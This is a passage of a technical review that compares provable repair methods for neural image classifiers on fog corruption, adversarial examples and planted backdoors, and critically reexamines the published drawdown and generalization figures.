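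| Foggy digits repaired | Hardswish: drawdown / generalization | GELU: drawdown / generalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 / 5.54 | 0.05 / 1.38 |
| 10 | 9.15 / 13.08 | 13.24 / 6.49 |
| 50 | 25.61 / 17.53 | 32.60 / 8.66 |
| 100 | 25.28 / 25.44 | 42.21 / 13.80 |

The ReLU network of the same size lost 1.28 points on clean digits and gained 31.53 on foggy ones. The GELU network repaired on 100 digits lost 42 points on clean digits and gained only 14 on foggy ones, so a lookup table would have been the better repair for almost any purpose.

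A likely cause is that APRNN's linear program requires each neuron to operate where its activation function is a straight line. Every ReLU neuron already does, but a Hardswish neuron whose sum is 0.5 has to move above 3 or below −3, a far bigger change than correcting the label requires. Tao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Fifteen kinds of corruption

Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison on digits. They repaired three networks for each of MNIST-C's 15 categories, which include fog, blur, stripes, shear and one category of uncorrupted images. For each category, they repaired up to 100 failures drawn from a set of 1,000 images and tested the repaired networks on the other 9,000.

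Their results for fog on the 6×100 network show why a common scale matters. The buggy network was right on 96.29% of clean digits and 23.20% of foggy ones. After APRNN's repair the figures were 93.65% and 56.21%. The drawdown is therefore 96.29 − 93.65 = 2.64 points and the gain is 56.21 − 23.20 = 33.01 points. The most any repair could have gained is 100 − 23.20 = 76.80 points, so APRNN achieved 43% of the possible improvement. The same steps for the other methods give this:

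| Method | Drawdown | Gain on fog | Share of possible gain | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRepair | 1.75 | 58.73 | 76% | 1.4 s |
| APRNN | 2.64 | 33.01 | 43% | 159 s |
| PRDNN | 6.88 | 6.83 | 9% | 5.3 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2,115 s |

Ma and colleagues report a generalization of 30.03% for PRDNN, more than half of APRNN's 56.21%, but PRDNN's improvement is only about a fifth of APRNN's. ProRepair generalizes clearly best by either measure, and has less drawdown than the other two methods that generalized at all.

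Fog is one of the harder corruptions and leaves a lot of room for improvement. Over all 15 categories, the average gain was 12.8 points for ProRepair, 5.0 for APRNN and about 1.5 for PRDNN, out of a possible 24.7. Average drawdown was 0.7 points for ProRepair, 2.9 for APRNN and 2.5 for PRDNN.

PRDNN's repair lowered accuracy on the generalization set in eight of the 15 categories. APRNN's repair also lowered it in eight, seven of which were the same. For example, when APRNN repaired the network on sheared digits, its accuracy on other sheared digits fell from 91.1% to 86.1%. Most of these categories are mild corruptions that the network already handled well, so there was little to gain, and the general damage from changing the weights outweighed the gain. ProRepair improved accuracy in all 15 categories, although by less than a percentage point in the six where the network had started above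 90%.

The category of uncorrupted images needs separate treatment because its images are the clean test digits, so the repair set lies inside the drawdown set. The buggy network got only about 40 of the 1,000 set-aside images wrong. After repair with ProRepair, the network got 98 more clean test digits right, but about 40 of those are the repaired images.

Drawdown was larger on the deeper networks. Averaged over all three networks, it was 1.76 points for ProRepair, 8.97 for APRNN and 10.39 for PRDNN. If the three networks count equally, drawdown on the two nine-layer networks must have averaged about 12 points for APRNN and about 14 for PRDNN. APRNN also failed to find a repair in some cases, such as rescaled digits on the 9×200 network.

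Ma and colleagues attribute ProRepair's advantage to training the early layers toward a box of features that the later layers already handle correctly. They tested part of this explanation by replacing the box with a single target point found by gradient descent. Clean accuracy stayed high, but generalization was significantly worse on fog, brightness and stripes. A point can lie at the edge of the region that gives the correct label, so images whose features miss it slightly can be misclassified, while features anywhere in the box give the correct label.

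The digit experiment, however, has no fine-tuning baseline. This is a serious omission because ProRepair itself trains by gradient descent for individual images, and we can't tell how well ordinary gradient descent on the same early layers would have done. In 2021, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings brought a smaller network to 79.5% on foggy digits with 3.2 points of drawdown. ProRepair reached 81.9% with 1.75 points, using single foggy images without the intermediate fog levels. This improvement is much smaller than ProRepair's lead over PRDNN and APRNN would suggest.

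### Which layer to change

Most of these methods require the user to choose a layer, and the choice can matter as much as the method. In the 2021 fog experiment, repairing the second layer caused less than half as much drawdown as repairing the third in every run, but generalized 1 to 6 points worse. The second layer has about 10,000 weights and the third about 1,000. With 100 lines, both repairs had to satisfy the same 144,216 inequalities (nine for each of the 16,024 points), and a linear program with ten times as many weights to adjust can probably satisfy them with smaller changes. Repairing the second layer also took 36 times as long.

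*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compares repairing the output layer with repairing the layer just before it, for three kinds of defect in convolutional networks that classify digits. The tool uses a constraint solver to produce ten "experts", each a copy of the network with a few weights corrected for one digit, and then combines them.

| Defect | Accuracy on it before repair | Inner layer: gain / drawdown | Output layer: gain / drawdown |
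| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary errors | 96.34% | 0.20 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Backdoor | 10.38% | 1.81 / 0.01 | 45.56 / 3.11 |
| Adversarial images | 28.37% | 3.87 / 4.15 | 10.40 / 3.14 |

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Here the backdoor made the network label any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Adversarial images contain small changes computed to cause errors. Ordinary errors have no separate drawdown figure because the gain is the change in accuracy on the standard test set.

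The output layer was much better for the backdoor and the inner layer was marginally better for ordinary errors, so Usman and colleagues conclude that neither layer is always best. They tried several ways of combining the experts and reported the results of whichever did best on the test data. For the backdoor, merging the experts into one network or using the most confident expert's output gave the full 45-point gain, while taking a vote among the experts, or falling back on the original network whenever they disagreed, gave none.

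*DeepProv* (2025) reports repairs to a digit network with 97.7% clean accuracy, made one layer at a time against six kinds of adversarial attack. Repairing the first layer gave the highest accuracy under five of the six. Under projected gradient descent, a common attack, the original network classified 3.5% of images correctly. Repairing the first layer raised this to 65.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Repairing the second layer raised it to 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, and repairing the third raised it to 11.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

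ProRepair's results also favor early layers, but an early layer may not suit PRDNN or APRNN. Early layers in a digit network are large, which makes the linear program harder to solve, and in APRNN changing one also changes which later neurons are on. Users may therefore have to try several layers and compare the results on held-out digits, both clean and corrupted. Fu and Li used the first hidden layer for PRDNN when they compared ordinary test errors, and PRDNN's loss of 290 images might have been smaller with another layer.

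### Who ran the comparison

The four groups that built these methods also ran nearly all the comparisons between them. PRDNN's score on fog depends heavily on the experiment.

| Run by | Network | Repair set | Layer changed | Drawdown | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021 | 3×100 | 100 lines | second | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2023 | 3×100 | 100 images | first | 2.1 | 23.3 |
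| Tao and colleagues, 2023 | 9×100 | 100 images | sixth | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2023 | 9×200 | 100 images | second | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | 6×100 | 100 images | best they found | 6.9 | 6.8 |

These rows may all be correct. Tao and colleagues, who developed APRNN, rewrote PRDNN inside their own tool, which made PRDNN faster and let them give both methods identical networks and specifications. That is good practice, but it means they also chose how to set up APRNN's main rival. The comparison would be more convincing if it came from a team that built neither method.

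Ma and colleagues, for example, had no stake in whether APRNN or PRDNN did better. They confirm that APRNN generalizes better, with 33 points on fog to PRDNN's 7. APRNN also had a lower average drawdown than PRDNN over their three networks, although its average was slightly higher on the 6×100 network. Like Tao and colleagues, they found almost no generalization from REASSURE. ProRepair's lead is larger than any of these differences, but so far only its developers have measured it on digits.

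They seem to have treated the older methods fairly. They tried to pick the best-performing layer for PRDNN and APRNN, while ProRepair followed one fixed rule for all small networks. APRNN's running times on the 6×100 network fall into two groups, 12 to 15 seconds for four categories and 97 to 159 seconds for the rest, so the chosen layer probably varied between corruptions. But "best-performing" is ambiguous when one layer has lower drawdown and another has higher generalization, as in the 2021 experiment.

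Two papers report very different drawdowns for APRNN on the two nine-layer networks, and the gap is hard to explain. Tao and colleagues measured 2.7 and 1.4 points for fog alone, while Ma and colleagues' averages over all 15 categories imply about 12. But on the 6×100 network, APRNN's drawdown for fog (2.6 points) was only slightly below its average (2.9). The gap could come from different layers or settings, or from an unlucky draw of repair images. The published tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much it would change if a different hundred digits were used for repair.

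## Experiments on larger image classifiers

Classifiers for photographs are much larger than digit networks. SqueezeNet, one of the smallest ImageNet classifiers, has 727,626 parameters, about eight times as many as the smallest digit network in the fog experiments. The linear programs used for repair grow with the number of weights, so researchers usually change only one layer of these larger classifiers, or part of one. The choice of layer often matters more than the choice of repair method.

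### Photographs with no common flaw

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet on up to 752 Natural Adversarial Examples. They applied PRDNN to each of ten layers in turn and compared it with fine-tuning all the layers until the network classified every one of those images correctly. The table gives drawdown in percentage points from the initial accuracy of 93.6% on nine classes.

| Photographs repaired | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 |
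| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 | 15.4 |

PRDNN's results look somewhat better than they should because its best layer was chosen using the same 500 or so test photographs on which it was evaluated. With 752 repairs, the better fine-tuning run reduced the number of correctly classified photographs by about 40 more than PRDNN did, and luck in choosing the layer is unlikely to explain a gap that large. With 100 repairs, the gap was only about 23 photographs, so PRDNN's advantage is less certain.

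In the digit experiments, fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate had roughly matched PRDNN. It may have done worse here mainly because it changed every layer while PRDNN changed only one, rather than because it uses gradient descent. PRDNN caused far more drawdown than fine-tuning when it changed the wrong layer. Its drawdown was highest when it repaired early layers and consistently lower for later ones, so Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing later layers in ImageNet networks.

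In the digit network, repairing the earlier of the two layers tested caused less drawdown, probably because that layer had more weights to adjust. An early convolutional layer, by contrast, has relatively few weights and applies them at every position in the image. The linear program therefore has to change each weight a lot, and each change affects every part of every photograph. With all 752 photographs, PRDNN proved that no repair existed for two of the ten layers, and it ran out of time on a third.

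In 2022, Fu and Li tested REASSURE's feature-space patches on photographs from the same collection. They cut AlexNet down to ten classes, replaced its last two layers with a small network of three hidden layers, and started the patch at the third-last hidden layer. The original network correctly classified 83.1% of the validation photographs.

| Photographs repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
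| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 68.9% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

REASSURE had no drawdown on digits, where its patches started at the pixels, but it lost 1.8 points here. This small loss is consistent with feature-space patches being less local.

The newly misclassified photographs were probably borderline cases. After 20 repairs, the largest change in any class probability for each photograph averaged only 0.0012 over the validation photographs. At least 1.8% of the photographs went from right to wrong, so the average change on those can't have been more than about 0.07. A change of that size flips a label only if the probabilities of the top two classes were within about 0.13 of each other.

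Retraining kept more accuracy than REASSURE with 20 and 50 repairs, although it had fixed only 48 of the 50 photographs when Fu and Li stopped it. It also changed the class probabilities by 0.4 to 0.5 on average, so the retrained network behaved very differently from the original despite having similar accuracy.

PRDNN lost 14.2 points after 50 repairs in Fu and Li's experiment, compared with the 5.1 points that Sotoudeh and Thakur reported after 400. The experiments used different networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best of ten layers to repair, while Fu and Li tried only the last layer, which has about 2,600 parameters in their network.

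A lookup table would have scored best on the measures used in both experiments. Neither experiment measured generalization, so Fu and Li's suggestion that feature-space patches might generalize better remained untested.

### Fog at other strengths

In 2023, Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair complete ImageNet classifiers. In one run, they repaired the first 50 Natural Adversarial Examples that each network misclassified. In a separate run, they repaired the first 50 photographs that each network misclassified under fog of severity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They changed a convolutional layer near the end of ResNet152 and a fully connected layer near the end of VGG19. All figures are in points.

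| Network and repair set | Top-1 drawdown | Top-5 drawdown | Top-1 generalization | Top-5 generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet152, adversarial | 1.33 | 0.66 | – | – |
| VGG19, adversarial | 0.72 | 0.33 | – | – |
| ResNet152, fog | 1.32 | 0.56 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| VGG19, fog | 0.02 | 0.00 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

The drawdown figures are precise because they come from all 50,000 validation photographs. After the fog repair, VGG19 classified ten fewer of these photographs correctly, and ResNet152 about 660 fewer.

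The generalization set is much smaller, with 200 images that show the 50 repaired photographs at the four other fog severities. The gains are therefore 38 images for ResNet152 and 46 for VGG19, a modest improvement for scenes the repair had already corrected. Tao and colleagues did not test the repaired networks on foggy versions of other photographs.

PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks, so this experiment doesn't show whether APRNN's advantage on digits carries over to ImageNet.

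### Repairing the last layer of a vision transformer

In 2024 Nawas and colleagues used PRoViT to repair vision transformers for thousands of photographs at once. If the repair set contains four of the 1,000 labels, only those four labels' scores can change. For each photograph in the set, the linear program requires the correct label's new score to exceed both the new scores of the other three and the original network's highest score for any label. The correct label then ranks first, because the remaining 996 scores don't change.

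Leaving out the other labels greatly reduces computation with almost no loss of quality. For 700 photographs, the reduced program took 261 seconds and the full last-layer program took 28,115. Generalization was 11.9 points with the reduced program and 12.0 with the full one, and drawdown was below 0.03 points with both.

Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the last layer until all the listed photographs were right, and a combination that fine-tunes briefly and then solves the linear program. Their main experiment used photographs under fog, frost, snow or altered brightness, at five severities and five angles. Five original photographs per label gave 500 repair images, and the other 45 gave 4,500 test images. This is a harder test than Tao and colleagues' because the scenes are new. With four labels, drawdown and generalization in points were:

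| Network | Linear program | Fine-tuning, last layer | Both | Fine-tuning, all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT | −0.01 / 44.8 | 0.28 / 54.3 | −0.01 / 50.0 | 81.5 / 36.2 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.01 / 43.8 | 0.22 / 53.4 | 0.08 / 49.1 | 76.8 / 24.7 |
| VGG19 | 1.03 / 50.1 | 56.0 / 52.9 | 46.0 / 52.7 | – |
| ResNet152 | 11.3 / 52.9 | 77.9 / 56.6 | 77.9 / 55.9 | – |

DeiT and ViT-L/32 are vision transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks. On the transformers, every last-layer repair gained more than 40 points with almost no drawdown, but fine-tuning all the layers destroyed their performance.

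The ResNet152 row shows that these gains can be misleading. Fine-tuning the network's last layer lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 78.31% to about 0.39%, or 196 right answers out of 50,000. Only 200 of the validation photographs have one of the four repaired labels, so the repaired network was probably giving one of those labels to nearly every photograph. It still has the highest generalization in the table because the generalization set contains only photographs with those four labels.

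The transformers' drawdown after last-layer repair was too small for anything so drastic to have happened. But the drawdown set contains only clean photographs, so a repaired transformer could still label snowy photographs of dogs "traffic light" far too often, and no test in the experiment would have caught it. Tao and colleagues' experiment with foggy 8s has the same weakness.

Some indirect evidence suggests that favoritism toward the repaired labels explains part of the gain. In another experiment, Nawas and colleagues repaired five foggy photographs per label for different numbers of labels. As the number of labels rose from 100 to 400, the linear program's generalization on ViT-L/32 fell from 8.6 to 5.4 points, and last-layer fine-tuning's fell from 21.7 to 11.5. Favoring the repaired labels helps less when there are more of them to choose from, which could explain the drop. But a program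 with more constraints is also harder to solve well, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Testing on foggy photographs from the unrepaired classes would separate the two explanations.

The drawdown from last-layer fine-tuning also grew as labels were added, reaching 5.7 points on ViT-L/32 with 400 labels, while the linear program's stayed at 0.12.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits transformers but not convolutional networks, and leave the reason to future work. Their results differ less clearly between the two architectures than this conclusion suggests. With the linear program alone, the drawdown of VGG19, a convolutional network, stayed between 1.0 and 1.9 points as the repair set grew from four labels to 20. That is much closer to the transformers' drawdown than to ResNet152's, which was between 11 and 21 points.

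One possible reason is the sign of the features. ResNet152's last layer receives averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so raising a label's weights raises its score on nearly every photograph. The features a transformer's last layer receives can be positive or negative, so the same change raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others. VGG19's features can't be negative either, but many may be exactly zero on a given photograph, which would limit how far a change spreads. Nobody seems to have tested this, though comparing the networks' features would be enough.

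Tao and colleagues' repair of an inner layer of ResNet152 had a much lower drawdown of 1.3 points. But they repaired 50 photographs rather than 2,000, so the difference may come from the size of the repair set as much as from the layer.

### Removing backdoors

Backdoors give a repair method something definite to generalize to, since every poisoned image contains the same trigger. Ma and colleagues planted them in 2025 in VGG and ResNet18 networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with a hundred classes, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). In the three main attacks, the trigger made the network give one label chosen by the attacker:

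- BadNets puts a small white square in the corner of the image.
- Blend mixes a random pattern into the whole image at 20% strength.
- TrojanNN adds a reversed watermark.

The repair set consisted of 50 poisoned images. The repaired network had to give each one its true label, and avoiding the attacker's label was not enough. The generalization set contained other poisoned images, and the drawdown set contained clean ones.

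Besides PRDNN and APRNN, Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with two methods that offer no guarantee. SEAM makes the network forget the backdoor and then restores its accuracy with further training. I-REPAIR locates and fine-tunes the weights most responsible for the failures. Both also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data. REASSURE could not handle networks of this size.

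These are six of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. Each cell gives drawdown followed by generalization, both converted to points.

| Network, dataset, attack | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN | SEAM | I-REPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, SVHN, BadNets | 1.0 / 86.2 | 1.3 / 11.1 | 1.5 / 10.4 | 33.0 / 50.4 | 1.4 / 44.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, BadNets | 3.1 / 77.7 | 1.2 / 24.5 | 0.7 / 18.1 | 49.6 / 29.2 | 8.8 / 44.9 |
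| ResNet18, GTSRB, Blend | 1.3 / 88.6 | 36.5 / 8.6 | 40.1 / 5.4 | 20.7 / 58.0 | 5.5 / 6.0 |
| VGG11, GTSRB, BadNets | 0.2 / 87.6 | 74.5 / 8.0 | 77.7 / 10.7 | 33.4 / 42.7 | 0.7 / 59.5 |
| VGG11, GTSRB, Blend | 0.9 / 87.6 | 89.2 / 9.4 | 92.2 / 10.6 | 17.1 / 54.3 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100, Blend | 2.8 / 28.5 | 57.2 / 3.8 | 62.8 / 4.9 | 31.3 / 2.3 | 28.5 / 1.6 |

Layer-LP repair preserved accuracy in a few cases, mostly on ResNet18 with the white square trigger. On CIFAR-10, PRDNN and APRNN had lower drawdown than ProRepair. But even there, most poisoned images outside the repair set still got the wrong label.

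Layer-LP repair greatly reduced the accuracy of the VGG networks. PRDNN lowered accuracy by at least 44 points in all 12 combinations with a VGG network, and APRNN lowered it by at least 39 points in the ten where it found a repair. After APRNN removed the Blend backdoor from the 50 listed traffic signs, VGG11 classified 5.4% of clean signs correctly, compared with 97.6% before. The guarantee still held, since VGG11 classified all 50 listed images correctly.

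ProRepair's drawdown averaged 1.9 points over the 24 combinations and never reached 5. Its average gain was about 67 points, but CIFAR-100 was harder, with gains of 28 to 59 points. I-REPAIR came close to ProRepair in a few cases and failed completely in others. It often couldn't even correct the 50 images it had been given, and against Blend it sometimes corrected none of them.

ProRepair also worked on networks without ReLU, which had been a serious problem for APRNN on digits. When Ma and colleagues used it to repair BadNets backdoors in networks with GELU activations, drawdown was 1.4 points on GTSRB and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. These tasks are too different from APRNN's digit task for a direct comparison.

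### Why late-layer repairs leave the backdoor in place

Ma and colleagues think layer-LP repairs generalize badly because these repairs keep the same neurons switched on. Earlier research found that poisoned images often activate certain neurons in a backdoored network unusually strongly. If a repair can't switch those neurons off, the trigger may keep working on images outside the repair set.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to which layers each method modifies. The features of each class form a cluster. APRNN doesn't move the clusters but changes how the later layers divide the feature space into labels, so whole clusters can end up with the wrong label. ProRepair doesn't change that division. In one example they plotted, APRNN lost nearly 40 points of accuracy and ProRepair lost 1.5.

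An ablation supports this second explanation. When the target was a single point instead of a box, accuracy on clean images stayed high but generalization was worse, as on digits. So the low drawdown seems to come from training the early layers, while the box mainly helps with generalization.

The explanation based on fixed neurons is weaker. A neuron can stay on without doing harm if the next layer gives its output zero weight. Suppose a neuron detects the white square and adds its output, with a weight of 2, to the score for the attacker's label. Changing that weight to 0 disables the backdoor, even though the neuron stays on. PRDNN could make this change if it were repairing the layer that contains the weight.

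To save memory, Ma and colleagues let PRDNN and APRNN change only some rows of one layer's weight matrix, following the settings from the original APRNN experiments. If the weights that carry the backdoor were outside those rows, neither method could have changed them.

Ma and colleagues also found that PRDNN and APRNN generalized better as the repair set grew from 10 to 100 images. They suggest that more images force the repair to correct more of the neurons involved. But PRDNN keeps every neuron's on/off state fixed whatever the size of the repair set, so its improvement must have come from better weights.

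The damage to clean accuracy depended on the attack. In the "all-to-all" version of BadNets, the white square shifts each image to the next class in the list, so a picture of class 3 becomes class 4. In the ordinary version, the square always produces the same label. On VGG11 and CIFAR-10, PRDNN's drawdown was 0.3 points for the all-to-all attack and 54.9 for the ordinary one, although it kept the neurons fixed in both.

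A network with the ordinary backdoor only has to detect the square, so its late features may contain little information about what the picture shows. A late-layer repair then has to recover the true label from that little information, which takes large changes to the weights. With the all-to-all backdoor, the network must classify the picture before it can shift the label, so the late features still identify the class. This would explain the difference in drawdown, but not why PRDNN generalized poorly on both attacks, gaining only 29 points on the all-to-all attack and 24 on the ordinary one.

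Several experiments could test whether fixed neurons are really the obstacle:

- Fine-tune the same rows of the same late layer on the same 50 images with ordinary gradient descent, which lets later neurons switch on and off. If generalization is just as poor, the choice of weights is to blame.
- Apply PRDNN to an early layer of a network small enough to fit in memory. The neurons would still be fixed, so good generalization would count against Ma and colleagues' explanation.
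- Find the neurons that the trigger activates and force them off after a PRDNN repair. If the remaining poisoned images then get their true labels, those neurons were keeping the backdoor alive.

As in the digit experiments, the comparison lacks plain fine-tuning of the early layers. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of ProRepair's 67-point average gain comes from its verified targets and how much from training the right layers.

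## Experiments on neighborhoods around an input

Correcting a single adversarial image does little good, because an attacker can usually compute another one almost identical to it. A useful repair has to hold for every small change to the original picture. Researchers describe these changes with the L∞ neighborhood of an input x₀, the set of all inputs in which no number differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than a radius r:

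B(x₀, r) = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ r for every i}.

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), r = 0.1 means that each pixel can independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The neighborhood is a box with one dimension for each pixel that may vary. A classifier is locally robust at x₀ if it gives every image in the box the correct label.

When a repair covers neighborhoods around images, generalization means local robustness around images that the repair did not include. A new adversarial image inside a repaired neighborhood belongs to the repair set, so correcting it counts as efficacy, although some papers report it as generalization.

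### Sixteen pixels and two very different drawdowns

In 2023, Tao and colleagues used APRNN to make a 3×100 digit network robust around one misclassified foggy digit at a time. Only 5 to 16 pixels could vary, because APRNN has to list every corner of the box of allowed inputs. For each of five images, they tried the first non-zero pixels and four random selections of pixels. Drawdown stayed under 0.5 points in every repair and under 0.2 in most. In a variant, they divided the whole image into as many as 14 blocks and let the pixels in each block change together, and drawdown stayed under 1 point.

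Ma and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 to compare APRNN with ProRepair, and got a much worse result for APRNN. These are the two set-ups at 16 dimensions:

| | Tao and colleagues, 2023 | Ma and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 3×100 | 3×100 |
| Radius | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Images | Misclassified foggy digits | Misclassified training digits |
| Pixels varied | First 16 non-zero, or 16 at random | First 16 non-zero |
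| Layers changed | First, then second | "Best-performing", not named |
| Time per repair | 13,193 s | Over 12,000 s |
| Worst drawdown | Under 0.5 points | 20.13 points |

In the re-run, APRNN completed 18 of 20 repairs at 16 dimensions. One linear program had no solution and another ran out of memory. ProRepair completed all 20 in under a second each and kept the network's accuracy steady. When fewer than ten pixels varied, the gap was small, and the worst losses were 1.28 points for APRNN and 0.41 for ProRepair.

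Each figure is the worst of roughly 20 repairs, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the discrepancy. A single unlucky run can produce the worst result, but Ma and colleagues describe significant losses at higher dimensions generally.

The clearest difference is in the images. Fog brightens the background, so the first non-zero pixels of a foggy digit are probably near the top edge of the picture, where clean digits are black. A repair could change how the network responds to those pixels with almost no effect on clean digits. In a clean digit, the first non-zero pixels are part of the handwriting. But Tao and colleagues found that the choice of pixels made little difference to drawdown, and their random selections must have included some pixels from the middle of the picture.

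Misclassified clean digits resemble the digits in the drawdown set, but this doesn't seem to make them harder to repair safely, at least as single points. When Ma and colleagues used APRNN to repair misclassified clean digits in a 6×100 network, accuracy rose from 96.29% to 96.74%, about as much as the repaired images would add by themselves. The resemblance could still matter when repairing a whole box around each digit.

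A different choice of layer could easily produce a gap this large, judging by the experiments on digits and photographs. The similar running times are weak evidence against this explanation, because they suggest linear programs of similar size, and the layers of this network differ greatly in size. Ma and colleagues also let each weight change by up to 10. With a tighter limit, the solver might have reported failure in cases where it returned a badly damaged network. The loose limit doesn't cause damage directly, because the program still looks for a small change.

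The two papers don't settle the question, but both teams have released their code, so someone could answer it by running both sets of images through both configurations.

APRNN did worse when Ma and colleagues required robustness in several neighborhoods at once. It could repair 20 neighborhoods of 11 dimensions but not five of 13 dimensions, although each set has 40,960 corners in total. The size of the linear program therefore can't be the only obstacle, which fits their objection that APRNN's fixed on/off pattern is harder to impose on a larger region.

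### ProRepair at higher dimensions

On color photographs from CIFAR-10, APRNN completed 15 of 20 repairs at nine dimensions and none at ten. ProRepair doesn't list corners, so Ma and colleagues could let up to 160 color values vary, each by 2/255 (two brightness levels in an ordinary image file). They attempted 50 repairs at each size and repeated the experiment with three verifiers. The simplest, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. The other two track how neurons depend on the input, and auto-LiRPA does so most precisely.

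| Values varied | Interval bounds | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 140 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

Each cell gives the number of successful repairs out of 50. With auto-LiRPA, larger neighborhoods caused more failures but no more drawdown, as average accuracy after repair stayed between 76.25% and 76.28% at every size. The number of failures depends heavily on the verifier. When its bounds are too loose, ProRepair may produce a correct network but be unable to prove it correct.

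Ma and colleagues also let all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit vary by 0.001, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts.

This is an advance in the number of dimensions, but the neighborhoods are tiny. Brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a box of radius 0.001 around a stored digit contains no other 8-bit image. The changes to all the pixels add up to at most 0.78, compared with 1.6 when 16 pixels each vary by up to 0.1. A defense against visible tampering would have to cover changes far larger than 0.001 in every pixel.

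These tests show that ProRepair can make a network robust around a chosen image with little loss of accuracy. None of them measured generalization, and a network made robust around one image of a 7 may be no more robust around another.

### How PatchPro builds and assigns its patches

PatchPro, the method in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, is designed to provide a guarantee for the repaired neighborhoods and robustness around other images. It leaves the original network N unchanged and trains a separate patch module for each neighborhood. In the digit experiments, each module is a single linear layer that maps the 784 pixels to the ten label scores and has about 7,850 parameters.

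An indicator checks whether the input x lies in one of the repaired neighborhoods. If x lies in neighborhood i, the output is N(x) + Pᵢ(x), where Pᵢ is the module for that neighborhood. Each module covers a whole box, whereas a REASSURE patch covers only one linear region.

The training uses a verifier called DeepPoly:

1. For each wrong label, DeepPoly computes an upper bound on how far its score could exceed the correct label's score anywhere in the neighborhood.
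2. PatchPro adds up the positive bounds and uses the sum as the training loss.
3. Gradient descent changes the module's weights to reduce the loss.
4. If the loss reaches zero, the correct label scores at least as high as any other throughout the neighborhood, and the repair is proved.

If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro splits the box and continues training.

An input outside every repaired neighborhood has no module of its own, so PatchPro switches on every module trained for the label that N gives the input. If N classifies a new picture as a 7, for example, PatchPro adds the outputs of all the modules trained on 7s. It chooses the modules based on the clean picture, before any attack, and keeps them for the whole neighborhood around that picture, including attacked copies.

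### PatchPro's results

PatchPro's developers compared it with six other methods on MNIST. PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE must have repaired the adversarial images as individual points, since none of them can handle a box over all 784 pixels. CARE looks for the neurons that cause the errors and adjusts them. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. ART trains the original network's weights with a loss computed by a verifier.

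The comparison uses four success rates as well as drawdown:

- The repair success rate (RSR) is the share of listed adversarial images that get the correct label, which is efficacy.
- The repair generalization rate (RGR) is the same share for ten other adversarial images from each repaired neighborhood.
- The defense success rate (DSR) is the share of repaired neighborhoods in which AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, finds no error.
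- The defense generalization success rate (DGSR) is the share of 10,000 test images around which AutoAttack finds no error.

Only DGSR measures robustness around images that the repair did not include. The table shows the results for a convolutional network with 100 repaired images and a radius of 0.1. Drawdown is in points and the rest are percentages.

| Method | RSR | Drawdown | RGR | DSR | DGSR |
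| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchPro | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |
| TRADES | 94 | 0.7 | 88.0 | 57 | 48.5 |
| APRNN | 100 | 0.1 | 46.0 | 0 | 8.6 |
| PRDNN | 100 | 1.0 | 69.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| REASSURE | 100 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 0 | 0.0 |
| CARE | 0 | 1.3 | 22.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| ART | 10 | 88.7 | 10.0 | 11 | 9.6 |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE corrected all 100 listed images, but AutoAttack still found an error in all 100 neighborhoods. After repair, ART's network probably gave almost every image the same label. Such a network is very hard to attack, but it is right only for images with that label.

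PatchPro had zero drawdown in every setting on MNIST, with up to 1,000 repaired images and radii of up to 0.3. Its DGSR on the three MNIST networks never fell below 91%.

### Why PatchPro's score for unseen images is misleading

The DGSR test gives PatchPro information that the other methods don't get. PatchPro chooses the modules based on N's label for the clean picture, so the attacker can't affect the choice. The choice of modules also reveals that label.

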